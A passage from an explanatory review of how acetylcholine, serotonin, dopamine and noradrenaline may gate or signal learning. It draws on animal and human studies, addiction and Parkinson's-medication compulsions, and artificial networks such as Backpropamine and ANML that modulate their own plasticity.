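After the burst of noise, 70 of the 77 cells in the dorsal (upper) striatum paused. The dopamine released then did not depend on how often the rat had recently won, so it was not a reward prediction error. The pause was also mistimed. It was deepest about 125 milliseconds after the noise, before the sensor detected any dopamine, and had ended by the time dopamine peaked. At the click, dopamine scaled with surprise in all three regions, but the dorsal cells showed little or no pause, and most cells in the ventral (lower) striatum fired more in proportion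 to the surprise. If the equation above were right, G would be 1 when M carried no reward prediction error and close to 0 when it did.

The rats had trained for more than three months, so the results don't fully rule out the theory. The click always followed the rat's own poke, so the rat could predict when a click would come, though not whether one would. When the hopper clicked unexpectedly outside the task, about three-quarters of the cells in the outer part of the dorsal striatum paused, as did about three-fifths of those in the inner part. Duhne and colleagues suggest that pauses mark events with unpredictable timing. A pause at such an event could still briefly enable learning, perhaps about which action caused the event, but Morris and colleagues had a different kind of learning in mind.

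A year later, Bouabid, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics for the learning and extinction*, reported results closer to the original theory in one part of the striatum. They implanted between 55 and 99 optical fibres in each mouse to measure acetylcholine release throughout the striatum. The mice learned that a light or a tone preceded water by three seconds. In the front of the dorsal striatum, acetylcholine dipped when events were better than expected and rose when they were worse, the opposite of dopamine's response. Other regions behaved differently, and in the ventral striatum the most prominent change was a larger early rise in acetylcholine.

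Bouabid and colleagues then silenced acetylcholine release in that front region. The mice learned the cues normally, but extinction, the loss of a learned response once the reward stops, was impaired. Silencing acts like a permanent pause, which would leave a gate like Morris's open all the time. Normal learning is therefore compatible with the gate theory, but it shows that dopamine does not need a precisely timed window, at least for an association this simple. The impaired extinction suggests that rises in acetylcholine may help weaken associations that no longer hold.

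Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, reached a similar conclusion about extinction in rats. Acetylcholine release rose when lever presses stopped producing rewards, and the rats lost the pressing habit sooner when the researchers used light to trigger bursts of firing in the cholinergic cells.

Their other experiments tested goal-directed behaviour. Rats learned that one lever gave sugar solution and another gave food pellets, and then the researchers swapped the outcomes. To find out what the rats expected from each lever, the researchers devalued one outcome and compared how much the rats pressed each lever. Continuous stimulation of the cholinergic cells, which abolishes their pauses, reversibly impaired the rats' ability to update their behaviour. The stimulation also raises the overall level of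 acetylcholine, so the experiment cannot show that the timing of the pauses was what mattered. The result does suggest that acetylcholine in this region affects how an animal revises its knowledge of which action leads to which outcome, and therefore whether it keeps pursuing a goal by a means that no longer works.

Acetylcholine can also trigger the dopamine that it supposedly gates. Miller-Hansen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Thalamus orchestrates local acetylcholine-dependent dopamine release in the learning striatum*, recorded from mice learning to stay on a rotating rod that gradually speeds up. In the inner part of the dorsal striatum, strong input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, preceded dopamine release by 100 to 150 milliseconds. A drug that blocks one class of acetylcholine receptor reduced this dopamine response. The effect grew over the first six days of training,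 was weaker when dopamine had been high in the previous few seconds, and did not carry information about slips or falls. The outer part showed no comparable effect. In at least one region, then, G would partly determine M, so a rule that multiplies an independent gate by an independent error is too simple there.

### Serotonin as a brake on reward

Theorists have long treated serotonin as dopamine's opposite. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a model by Daw and colleagues in which brief bursts of serotonin carry a punishment prediction error. The roles of the slower background levels are less settled. According to *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, background serotonin in the same model tracks the average rate of reward, and background dopamine tracks the average rate of punishment. Later theorists proposed the reverse.

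Daniel Cardozo Pinto, Robert Malenka and colleagues at Stanford ran the first experiment to control both dopamine and serotonin in the same animal, published in Nature in November 2024. They engineered mice in which the neurons releasing each chemical responded to a different colour of light. As the mice learned that a tone and a flashing light predicted sugar water, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose at the reward and serotonin fell.

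The researchers then used light to blunt both responses at once, and the mice did not learn. Blunting only one response helps show how the two signals combine. If the fall in serotonin opened a gate for dopamine, removing either signal should stop learning altogether, but if the two signals add up, removing one should only weaken it. Weiler's *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning* reports that restoring either signal alone was not enough for the mice to learn, whereas The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning* reports that manipulating one population at a time weakened performance but did not block it.

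In *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons* (2026), Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues later summarised their findings as showing that a stimulus needs both signals to be maximally reinforcing. That summary fits the two signals adding together better than one gating the other, although a gate that the laser had only partly closed would give the same result. In another test, mice could choose between places where they received a boost of dopamine, a dip in serotonin, or both, and they preferred the place where they received both.

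In a control experiment, the double manipulation also made mice drink less sugar water, so they may have learned less because the sugar had become less attractive. Serotonin would then be changing how rewarding the sugar was rather than controlling whether connections can change.

The 2026 study identifies a circuit through which dopamine and serotonin oppose each other. Most neurons in the striatum carry one of two dopamine receptors, D1 or D2. In brain slices, dopamine made D1 neurons fire more and D2 neurons fire less. Serotonin excited the D2 neurons and had no significant effect on the D1 neurons. Drugs that block two types of serotonin receptor eliminated this excitation.

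The researchers then disabled the gene for one of these receptors, 2C, in mice, in either their D1 or their D2 neurons. Always in the same place, they gave the mice a small dose of cocaine, which releases both chemicals. Mice without the receptor in their D2 neurons came to prefer that place more strongly than control mice did, but mice without it in their D1 neurons did not. Serotonin acting on D2 neurons therefore limits how reinforcing the drug is. The slice recordings measured firing, not lasting changes at synapses, so they don't show whether serotonin opposes learning directly or only the activity that drives it.

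Serotonin may act as a brake only in some brain regions. In *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value*, Spring and Nautiyal (2024) measured serotonin in the inner part of the dorsal striatum while mice drank evaporated milk. Serotonin began to rise about two seconds before the first lick, and it rose further for more concentrated milk. The mice's internal state, such as thirst, also affected the response. Ilana Witten, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the Stanford work, told The Transmitter that serotonin should promote dopamine activity through another region, the lateral habenula. Malenka said he did not believe his team had found a general principle.

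### Serotonin as a forecast

Both rewards and punishments can activate serotonin neurons, which is awkward for any theory that ties serotonin to only one of them. Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2023), in *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, offer an explanation based on how these cells work. Serotonin neurons adapt very strongly, so they respond sharply to a change in their input and then settle. If the input is the animal's estimate of future reward, v, the firing rate is

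firing = (1 + A) × v − A × u, or zero if this is negative

where u is a running average of the neuron's own recent firing and A is the strength of adaptation.

Suppose A is 2 and the neuron has settled, with v, u and the firing rate all equal to 1. A cue for reward raises v to 2. Firing jumps to 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, then falls towards 2 as u rises to match v. Suppose instead that a puff of air in the face lowers v from 1 to 0. The neuron falls silent, and u drops to, say, 0.4. When the puff ends and v returns to 1, firing jumps to 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.2, more than double its usual rate. This burst comes from the improvement when the punishment stops, though it can look like a response to the punishment itself.

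The same equation explains why an unexpected reward produces a bigger burst than an expected one, and why background firing is higher during a run of rewards than during a run of punishments. In mouse recordings, the model usually predicted firing several times better than its closest rival. The later version, Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025), *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, adds that the brain has reason to use such a code because it takes fewer spikes than broadcasting value directly. Receiving cells respond slowly enough to average the bursts and recover v. In McFadden's *uOttawa-led research team deciphering what serotonin is saying inside our brains*, Harkin describes the signal as a best guess about the near future combined with "how quickly that guess is improving".

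If this is right, serotonin broadcasts something close to the value function, which is neither a gate nor an error, although other parts of the brain could compute an error from it. But value could be hard to distinguish from the animal's bodily state. A follow-up, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, found that firing between trials reflected rewards over the previous 100 trials or so, roughly 10 to 20 minutes. The animals' licking mostly followed more recent rewards, and a model of declining thirst explained slow changes in licking better than a model of value did. One reviewer noted that the small number of neurons made it hard to separate value from thirst.

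Another account does make serotonin a gate. In *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2022) recorded serotonin neurons while mice foraged for rewards with changing probabilities. They fitted a model in which the mouse estimates two forms of uncertainty and uses them to adjust its learning rate. The neurons' activity tracked both forms of uncertainty. When the researchers temporarily inhibited serotonin neurons, the mice's learning changed as it did in the model after a simulated lesion of the mechanism that adjusts learning rate.

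Stimulation experiments also support this role. In *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, activating serotonin neurons made mice learn more from the outcome of a choice, but only after long gaps between trials. Matias, Lottem and colleagues (2017), in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, found that these neurons respond to both positive and negative prediction errors. Such a signal could plausibly gate learning, but it would be a poor teaching signal because it rises whether an outcome is better or worse than expected.

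The forecast and learning-rate accounts may be compatible, and Grossman and Cohen co-authored both. When a lever stops delivering rewards, the value of pressing it falls and uncertainty rises at the same time, so recordings alone may not separate the two quantities. Harkin and colleagues also leave open how the brain uses the value signal. Serotonin neurons could encode a forecast, while the brain areas that receive it learn faster when the forecast changes suddenly. To test this, researchers would need to manipulate serotonin as well as record it, in a task where value and uncertainty vary independently.

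### Which assignments survive

The broadest test in people is a meta-analysis by Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025), *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*. It pools 107 placebo-controlled drug studies in healthy volunteers, 68 on dopamine and 39 on serotonin. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Behaviour | Raising dopamine | Raising serotonin |
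|---|---|---|
| Learning from, or sensitivity to, reward | 0.26 | no clear effect |
| Learning from, or sensitivity to, punishment | no clear effect | 0.32 |
| Discounting of delayed or effortful rewards | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vigour in pursuit of reward | 0.32 | no clear effect |

An effect of 0.32 is modest: it would put the average person on the drug ahead of about 63% of those on placebo. The dopamine results also depend on a judgement about dosage. Low doses of some drugs may have the opposite of their usual effect, so Mkrtchian and colleagues reversed the sign of the effects in those studies. Without this step, their conclusions about dopamine's effects on reward learning and discounting changed. The drugs also act for hours across the whole brain, so these studies cannot show what a half-second burst does.

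These experiments contradict every strict pairing of one chemical with one job. Doya's pairing of serotonin with patience fits the results best. Raising serotonin in people made them give delayed rewards more weight. *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin* reports that activating serotonin neurons made mice wait about 30% longer for food before giving up.

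But serotonin may make animals more patient by raising their confidence that a reward will come, rather than by changing their discount factor, as Miyazaki (2024) proposes in *Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus encode probability rather than value*. A mouse that puts the chance of food at 90% will wait longer than one that puts it at 50%, even if both discount the future equally. Recordings from monkeys fit a broader signal. In *Dorsal raphe neurons integrate the values of reward amount, delay, and uncertainty*, Feng, Bromberg-Martin and Monosov (2024) found neurons that combine all three attributes in the serotonin system's main source. The evidence that serotonin increases patience is therefore stronger than the evidence for Doya's explanation that it does so through the discount factor.

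Drug studies in people support a link between serotonin and punishment on average, but serotonin neurons also respond to rewards and to cues that predict them. Acetylcholine influences how readily connections between neurons change, as the learning rate does in Doya's model. But it cannot be a single learning rate for the whole brain, because it rises in one part of the striatum while it falls in another, and serotonin also appears to adjust learning rates.

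Noradrenaline is the hardest to judge because the evidence for both of its proposed roles is mostly indirect. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* found that uncertainty changed both how rats chose and how fast they learned. It suggests that noradrenaline could be involved through the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity tracks how changeable a task is and which sends signals to the locus coeruleus, the main source of noradrenaline. Steady firing in the locus coeruleus seems to accompany exploration, while short bursts seem to accompany the use of what the animal already knows. If so, Doya's randomness and Yu and Dayan's unexpected uncertainty could be two effects of one signal, since an animal that suspects the rules have changed has good reason to learn faster and to try other options. Neither theory predicted the result in visual cortex,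 where noradrenaline strengthened marked synapses and serotonin weakened them.

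## When drugs, disease or stimulation alter the signal

Cocaine raises dopamine in a rat that has found no food, and a laser can do the same in a mouse. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors all day, regardless of what the patient is doing. In all these cases, the signal no longer tracks how well things are going, which makes them useful for studying which parts of a goal come from the signal and which come from elsewhere.

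### Testing whether an outcome is a goal

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits with outcome devaluation, a test that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed in the early 1980s. The experimenter makes the outcome worse without letting the animal learn anything new about the action. As *Place vs. Response Learning* describes, the usual method is to pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill.

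The rat first learns to press a lever for pellets. Later, with the lever removed, it eats pellets and gets an injection that makes it sick, until it avoids them. Then the lever returns, but pressing it produces nothing. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a habit would fade. Without them, it can cut back only by combining two things it learned separately: the lever gives pellets, and pellets are now bad. Adams found in 1982 that devaluing the pellets this way reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets in training, but not in rats that had earned 500.

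Feeding an animal beforehand is a gentler way to devalue food, but a full animal might press less just because it is sluggish. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controls for sluggishness by using two flavours of a nutrition drink. The mice pressed a lever for one flavour and got the other outside the task. They had 45 minutes to drink the earned flavour before one test and the other flavour before another test. They drank about the same amount each time, so only the worth of the earned flavour differed. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they had just drunk their fill of the flavour that the lever used to deliver.

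Drugs that raise dopamine can make behaviour fail this test. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats given amphetamine before training kept pressing for a food they had been taught to avoid by pairing it with lithium chloride. Yet they went to the food tray less often, so they had not forgotten that the food was bad. When pressing delivered the food again, rats that received no further drug at the test pressed less. Until then, their knowledge of the food's worth had guided their visits to the tray but not their pressing, which makes it hard to say what such a rat "wants" without specifying the action.

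*Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports a similar shift towards habit in rats with a single lever. But in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that produced different foods. After eating one of the foods, they favoured the lever for the other, whether or not they had received cocaine. A choice between two outcomes encourages an animal to keep track of which action produces which, so cocaine seems to make habits more likely without destroying the ability to pursue a goal.

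A human version of the test also gave a mixed result. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* presents a study of 72 people with cocaine dependence and 53 controls, who learned actions that earned points towards money or prevented an electric shock. Long training to earn points made the people with cocaine dependence less sensitive to whether the points were still worth having, but long training to avoid shocks had no such effect. The comparison cannot establish that cocaine caused the difference, because people who form habits easily may also be more likely to become dependent.

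### Working for dopamine itself

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. David Redish's *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) reports that animals would pass up many other rewards for this stimulation, and that in later experiments on people, the stimulation people sought most was not always the most pleasant. But an electrode excites every kind of fibre near its tip, so these experiments could not show that dopamine was responsible.

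Researchers can use light to activate only dopamine neurons. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that untrained mice quickly learned to press for such stimulation. Unlike pressing for food, this pressing did not decline with satiation. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their rate of pressing, apparently to keep the stimulation at a certain level. The mice adapted their means as goal-directed animals should, although there was no outcome in the outside world for them to pursue.

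In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues, 2015), mice could press a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons with a laser, up to 80 times a day for 12 days. They soon reached the daily limit in under an hour. Thirty days after the last session, they still pressed the lever vigorously when it turned on only the light that had accompanied the laser.

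The researchers then gave other trained mice a mild half-second foot shock with every third stimulation. Of 34 mice, 23 carried on at nearly their old rate and 10 almost stopped. Five of 22 mice persisted when the reward was cocaine, and none of 13 did when it was sugar. The sugar result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had set the shock strong enough to stop mice pressing for sugar completely, and these mice had free access to food. Hungry mice might well have put up with the shock. The comparison between laser stimulation and cocaine does not have this problem, though a laser acts much faster than a drug.

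Before the shocks began, both groups of self-stimulating mice had taken the same number of stimulations and worked equally hard for them. They also reacted equally fast to hot water on the tail, so lower sensitivity to pain does not explain why some persisted. But the mice that later persisted had already made more useless presses in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it. This habit grew during training, so the vulnerability may not be entirely innate.

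The persistent mice had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. In another group of 16 mice, only 5 persisted while a drug quietened neurons there, and 14 persisted once the drug was gone. Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) describes the team's next experiments, in which 60% of mice persisted. These mice had stronger synapses from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum. Weakening those synapses made the mice less willing to risk a shock, and strengthening them in mice that had given up made those mice start again. Each change lasted six days.

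The commentary called for the same test with drugs, and *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022) has since provided part of that test. Among mice taking cocaine at the risk of a shock, those that persisted also had unusually strong synapses in the dorsal striatum. Other studies, including *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, have found the same split between persistent and sensitive mice.

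So some mice accepted shocks that others avoided, even though their histories of dopamine were nearly identical. The dopamine made all of them want the stimulation, but whether that want outweighed a competing one depended on connections that the stimulated neurons do not reach directly. Researchers disagree about what kind of want it is. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher contrasts the self-stimulation results, which suggest too much control by the cortex over behaviour, with studies of drug users and animals that suggest too little control and too much habit. One possible resolution is that seeking a drug and taking it are separate behaviours, which may depend on different circuits. Resistance to shock cannot settle the question, because an animal might ignore a punishment out of habit or because it judges the reward to be worth it.

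### An error that learning cannot cancel

In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the error shrinks as the agent learns to expect a reward, so the learned value settles. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if a drug produced some dopamine directly, however well the brain had predicted it. Leaving out the discount for delay, his version of the error is

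δ = the larger of [reward + V(next situation) − V(previous situation) + D] and D

where D is the extra dopamine from the drug. Because δ can never fall below D, every dose raises the value of whatever led to it.

The floor under the error matters more than the extra dopamine. Without the floor, V would stop rising once it equalled the reward plus D, so the drug would act like a slightly larger reward. The table shows a cue's value after different numbers of rewards, with a reward of 1, D set to 0.025 as in Redish's simulations, and each update equal to half the error.

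| Times received | Food | Drug without the floor | Drug with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.024 | 1.059 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 2.184 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 7.184 |

A real brain might have such a floor if dopamine neurons could not pause deeply enough to offset what the drug adds. Redish notes, in a different context, that these neurons' pauses are far smaller than their bursts.

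In the model, a drug is attractive at first because it is rewarding, and the small uncancelled part of the signal becomes the main influence only with repeated use. Someone who never takes the drug, perhaps for fear of becoming addicted, never learns the inflated value. Redish did not believe that values grow forever in a real brain. He also tried making each dose reduce the effect of dopamine by 1%, so that the hundredth dose had about 37% of the original effect. Values then stayed finite, and the simulated agents behaved much as before.

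The model also fits the way drug users respond to cost. They buy less when prices rise, and they turn down cocaine more often when the alternative is a larger sum of money. They are usually more responsive to cost than the drinker in William James's psychology textbook, recalled by Holton and Berridge (2014) in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, who would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. But their use falls less steeply than demand for most other goods. Redish's simulated agents showed the same pattern, because a fixed cost matters less as the drug's value grows.

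A better test uses a prediction that other theories do not make. If cocaine always produces a prediction error, a second cue should gain value even when the first already predicts the drug, so blocking should not occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rats and found that blocking did occur.

This counts against the model, but how much depends on the size of D. With the numbers in the table, the second cue would gain only 0.0125 from each pairing, and a short experiment could easily miss a gain that small. A larger D would make blocking fail visibly. Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking with a laser, so added dopamine can have the effect that Redish assumed. But cocaine raises dopamine more slowly and for much longer than a laser does, which may be why the results differ.

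Redish's 2021 review describes a test of a second prediction. Marks and colleagues taught rats that two levers gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model, even a small dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results again did not fit. A third prediction partly succeeded. Experienced animals should have one surge of dopamine at the cue and another at the drug, and researchers have observed both. However, the two surges occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, and the model has only one signal.

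Redish now thinks the model may describe only the minority of animals that become addicted. Jaffe and colleagues reported in 2014 that all their rats showed blocking when the reward was food, and most did when it was nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine instead learned about the second cue, as the model predicts. This is encouraging, but it comes from one study of nicotine, not cocaine. Nobody had yet tested whether the rats that don't show blocking are also the ones that will cross an electrified floor for cocaine. More recently, Dudhabhate and Costa listed the idea that addiction is an unbounded prediction error among proposals that researchers still debate extensively.

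A more modest claim survives, which is that a drug can teach an animal to overvalue whatever leads to it. But this overvaluation depends on how experimenters measure it. Redish describes experiments in which each dose required twice as many presses as the one before. Rats pressed more times for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let such rats choose between the two, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish proposes that repeated pressing relies on habit and choosing relies on planning, and that these two systems assign different values to cocaine. If he is right, an altered signal can inflate an action's value in one part of the brain while another part still assigns a higher value to something else.

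### Compulsions on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, especially those that supply the dorsal striatum, which makes movement slow and stiff. Patients take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. An agonist stays in the body for hours, so it stimulates the receptors equally whether the patient has just won a bet or lost one.

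In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 treated patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Interviewers who did not know which drugs a patient was taking screened for four compulsions. They found problem gambling in 5.0% of patients, compulsive buying in 5.7%, compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5% and binge eating in 4.3%. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, against 6.9% of the others.

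The cross-sectional survey examined each patient once, so it could not show whether the compulsion began after the drug. Patients were also not randomly assigned to take an agonist. Doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who had more compulsions, although the association with agonists remained after the researchers adjusted for age and other factors. The survey would count a patient who had stopped taking an agonist because of gambling as a non-user, which would make the drugs look safer than they are. Every patient was receiving some treatment, so the 6.9% is not the rate for Parkinson's disease alone.

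A French study published in 2018 by Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues, which followed 411 patients for up to five years, dealt with some of these problems. Among patients with no compulsion at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a compulsion within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. Compulsions were more common with higher doses and longer treatment, and they faded gradually after patients stopped taking agonists. The rates are much higher than in the American survey partly because the French study counted everyone who developed a problem over five years, including people who later recovered.

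Parkinson's disease itself does not seem to produce these urges. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. A common explanation is that a dose high enough to help the depleted dorsal striatum is too high for the ventral striatum, which has lost less of its dopamine. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (2026) supports this "overdose hypothesis" with cases among people whose dopamine neurons are not degenerating but who take agonists for other conditions, such as restless legs syndrome or a benign pituitary tumour. But compulsions are more common in Parkinson's disease than in restless legs syndrome, so brain damage probably adds to the risk.

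An agonist could also distort learning by weakening the effect of losses. When a gambler loses, dopamine neurons pause, but the drug keeps stimulating the receptors that would normally detect the pause. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that patients on medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off medication showed the opposite bias. A person who learns much more from wins than from losses will come to overvalue a slot machine. Suppose that wins and losses of 1 are equally likely, and that the drug halves the effect of each loss. The average outcome is zero, but the gambler learns as if it were 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per bet.

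The same drugs led different people to gambling, shopping, sex or food, so the drugs did not specify what each person came to pursue. Most people already find these activities rewarding and can easily repeat them. In Weintraub's survey, compulsions were more common among patients with a family history of gambling problems and among those living in the United States. All this fits the claim that a broadcast signal carries no information about its cause, and that the content of a goal comes from the person's history and surroundings.

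### Wanting that changes without learning

A few patients come to crave the medication itself and take far more than prescribed. They do not necessarily like it more than other patients do, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. This separation of wanting from liking is central to the theory, which Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993. Berridge had studied rats' facial expressions because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Redish reports that changing dopamine altered how much the rats sought a reward but not these expressions of pleasure, whereas drugs acting on opioid receptors did.

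Robinson and Berridge use the term "incentive salience" for the pull that dopamine gives a reward or its cue at the moment an animal encounters it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs that a cue has incentive salience: the animal approaches the cue, works to obtain the cue alone, and tries harder to get the reward when the cue appears. In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to drug cues, so the user wants the drug more even if it is no more pleasurable.

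This pull depends on the state of the body as well as on past learning. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a cue for food is powerful when an animal is hungry and weak when it is full. Animals could still have learned this difference, because most have encountered food in both states. Salt is a cleaner test, because laboratory diets contain plenty of it and a rat may never have been short of it.

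In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge used this fact in an experiment. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall, rats received a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and whenever another slid out, they received sugar. The rats soon began to avoid the salt lever. The researchers then gave the rats injections that depleted their sodium for the first time, and presented the salt lever again without any salt. The rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it, much as they did with the sugar lever. They had never tasted salt when it was pleasant to them, so they could not have learned to like the lever from reward.

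This result is hard to explain if wanting is a stored value that only a broadcast signal can change. The salt lever's value was negative at the end of training. No salt followed the lever after that, so no better-than-expected outcome had raised its value before the rats approached it. Gating and prediction errors may well explain how the rats learned that the lever meant salt, but the change from avoidance to approach needs another explanation.

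*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* adds a factor that represents the animal's current state and adjusts a cue's value whenever the cue appears. If the salt lever's stored value is −1, multiplying it by any positive number leaves it negative. Adding 2 would make it +1, but adding 2 to every cue's value would also make the sugar lever more attractive. The adjustment has to apply only to cues for salt, so the brain must store what the lever predicts as well as how good or bad it was. Outcome devaluation requires the same kind of knowledge, but here the rats responded at once to salt's new value by approaching and nibbling a metal lever, even though touching it had never given them salt.

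The model also applies to drugs, because amphetamine can strengthen the pull of a sugar cue in the same way as a change in bodily state. This suggests a second explanation for compulsions in Parkinson's patients, that an agonist makes existing cues more attractive without any new learning. If so, the urges should start and stop with the drug. If the drug instead distorts what people learn from wins and losses, the urges should build up over time and outlast it. The slow onset and gradual fading in the French study favour some role for learning, but doctors also raise doses over the years and withdraw the drugs in stages, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

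Dopamine's role in the salt effect is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in the midbrain responded differently to the taste of salt depending on the animal's sodium balance, as the theory predicts. But in the same study, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the animals' appetite for salt. That experiment tested salt itself, not a learned cue, so dopamine might still be necessary to make the lever attractive.

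## Artificial networks that control their own plasticity

Researchers can read every connection in an artificial network and switch off one signal without disturbing the rest, which they cannot do in a rat. Engineers have built several networks with a version of the neuromodulatory gate, mostly to stop new learning from overwriting old or to keep a long-trained network able to learn. Their experiments show that such a gate can help, but show much less about what goals a learner with a gate would develop.

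### A network that produces its own signal

Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, trained networks to control the plasticity of their own connections from moment to moment. Each plastic connection has two parts:

connection strength = w + α × H

The first part, w, stays fixed while the network is in use. The second part contains H, which starts at zero and can move between −1 and 1, and α, which sets how much H matters. In the version with an eligibility trace, E, two updates happen at every step:

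H ← H + M × E

E ← (1 − η) × E + η × pre × post

This is a three-factor rule in which M is an output of the network itself, rather than the reward or a prediction error. M is a single number that reaches every plastic connection. The latest reward is only one of the network's inputs, and training determines how M responds to it.

Training has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the network runs through an episode of 200 steps, and H changes by the rule above. In the outer loop, gradient descent adjusts w, α, η and the connections that produce M so that the network earns more reward in later episodes. H then returns to zero. The outer loop represents evolution, and each episode represents one animal's life.

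In one task, every episode began with four new random patterns, one of which was the target. In each of about 15 trials, the network saw two patterns in turn and had to report whether the target was among them, earning 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Networks with a modulated gate learned the task, while networks with ordinary Hebbian plasticity or no plasticity failed. When every episode used the same four simple patterns, ordinary plasticity was enough, though somewhat slower. The gate seems to have mattered most when the network had to memorise both unfamiliar patterns and their value.

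Modulated networks also collected more reward in a maze with a hidden goal, but the gains in predicting text were small. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, fell from 104.3 to 103.8 with ordinary plasticity and to 102.5 with modulation and a trace. Modulation without a trace did almost as well.

In one successful run, the learned signal M tended to go negative after a reward and positive after a punishment, and in another it did the opposite. The equations allow this because reversing the sign of M reverses H, and if α is reversed as well, α × H is unchanged and the network would behave identically. Someone recording M would also need to know α to tell whether a burst marked success or failure, much as the effect of dopamine on a neuron depends on its receptors.

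### A second network as a mask

*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) describes ANML, a system that puts the gate in a separate network. A prediction network classifies images, and a neuromodulatory network receives the same image and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron feeding the prediction network's last layer. The system multiplies each neuron's activity by its number.

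This mask also limits learning. In gradient descent, a last-layer weight changes in proportion to the error at its output and the activity at its input. If a neuron's activity is 2 and its mask is 0.05, the last layer receives only 0.1, and the weights leaving that neuron change a twentieth as much as they would without the mask.

In the earlier example, a simple gate could not protect the apple memory from the pear because the two fruits shared neurons. A mask can reduce this overlap. Masking cut the share of neurons that an image activated in this layer from about 53% to about 6%. If each image activated a random selection of neurons, the overlap between two images would fall from 28% of the layer to about 0.3%.

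Beaulieu and colleagues prepared the system with 963 kinds of handwritten character. In each round, they trained a copy of the prediction network on one character for 20 steps, then tested it on that character and a random sample of all the others. They used the errors to adjust both networks' starting weights, directly optimizing them for learning without forgetting. Then they froze the neuromodulatory network and taught the system 600 new characters one after another, using 15 images of each and showing each image only once.

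ANML correctly classified 63.8% of new images of those characters. An earlier method with similar preparation but no mask scored 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its last layer could change, so restricting which layers learn accounts for a good part of the improvement over the original method. ANML scored 71% when it received the same training images in shuffled order, which removes most of the forgetting problem. Having few active neurons doesn't fully explain the improvement either, since the earlier method had even fewer.

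ANML's mask fits the definition of a gate because it affects how much a connection changes, while the labels determine the direction of the change. Unlike a broadcast signal, the mask has a separate value for each neuron. It also depends on the image rather than on anything that happens after the image is shown.

### NeuMoSync

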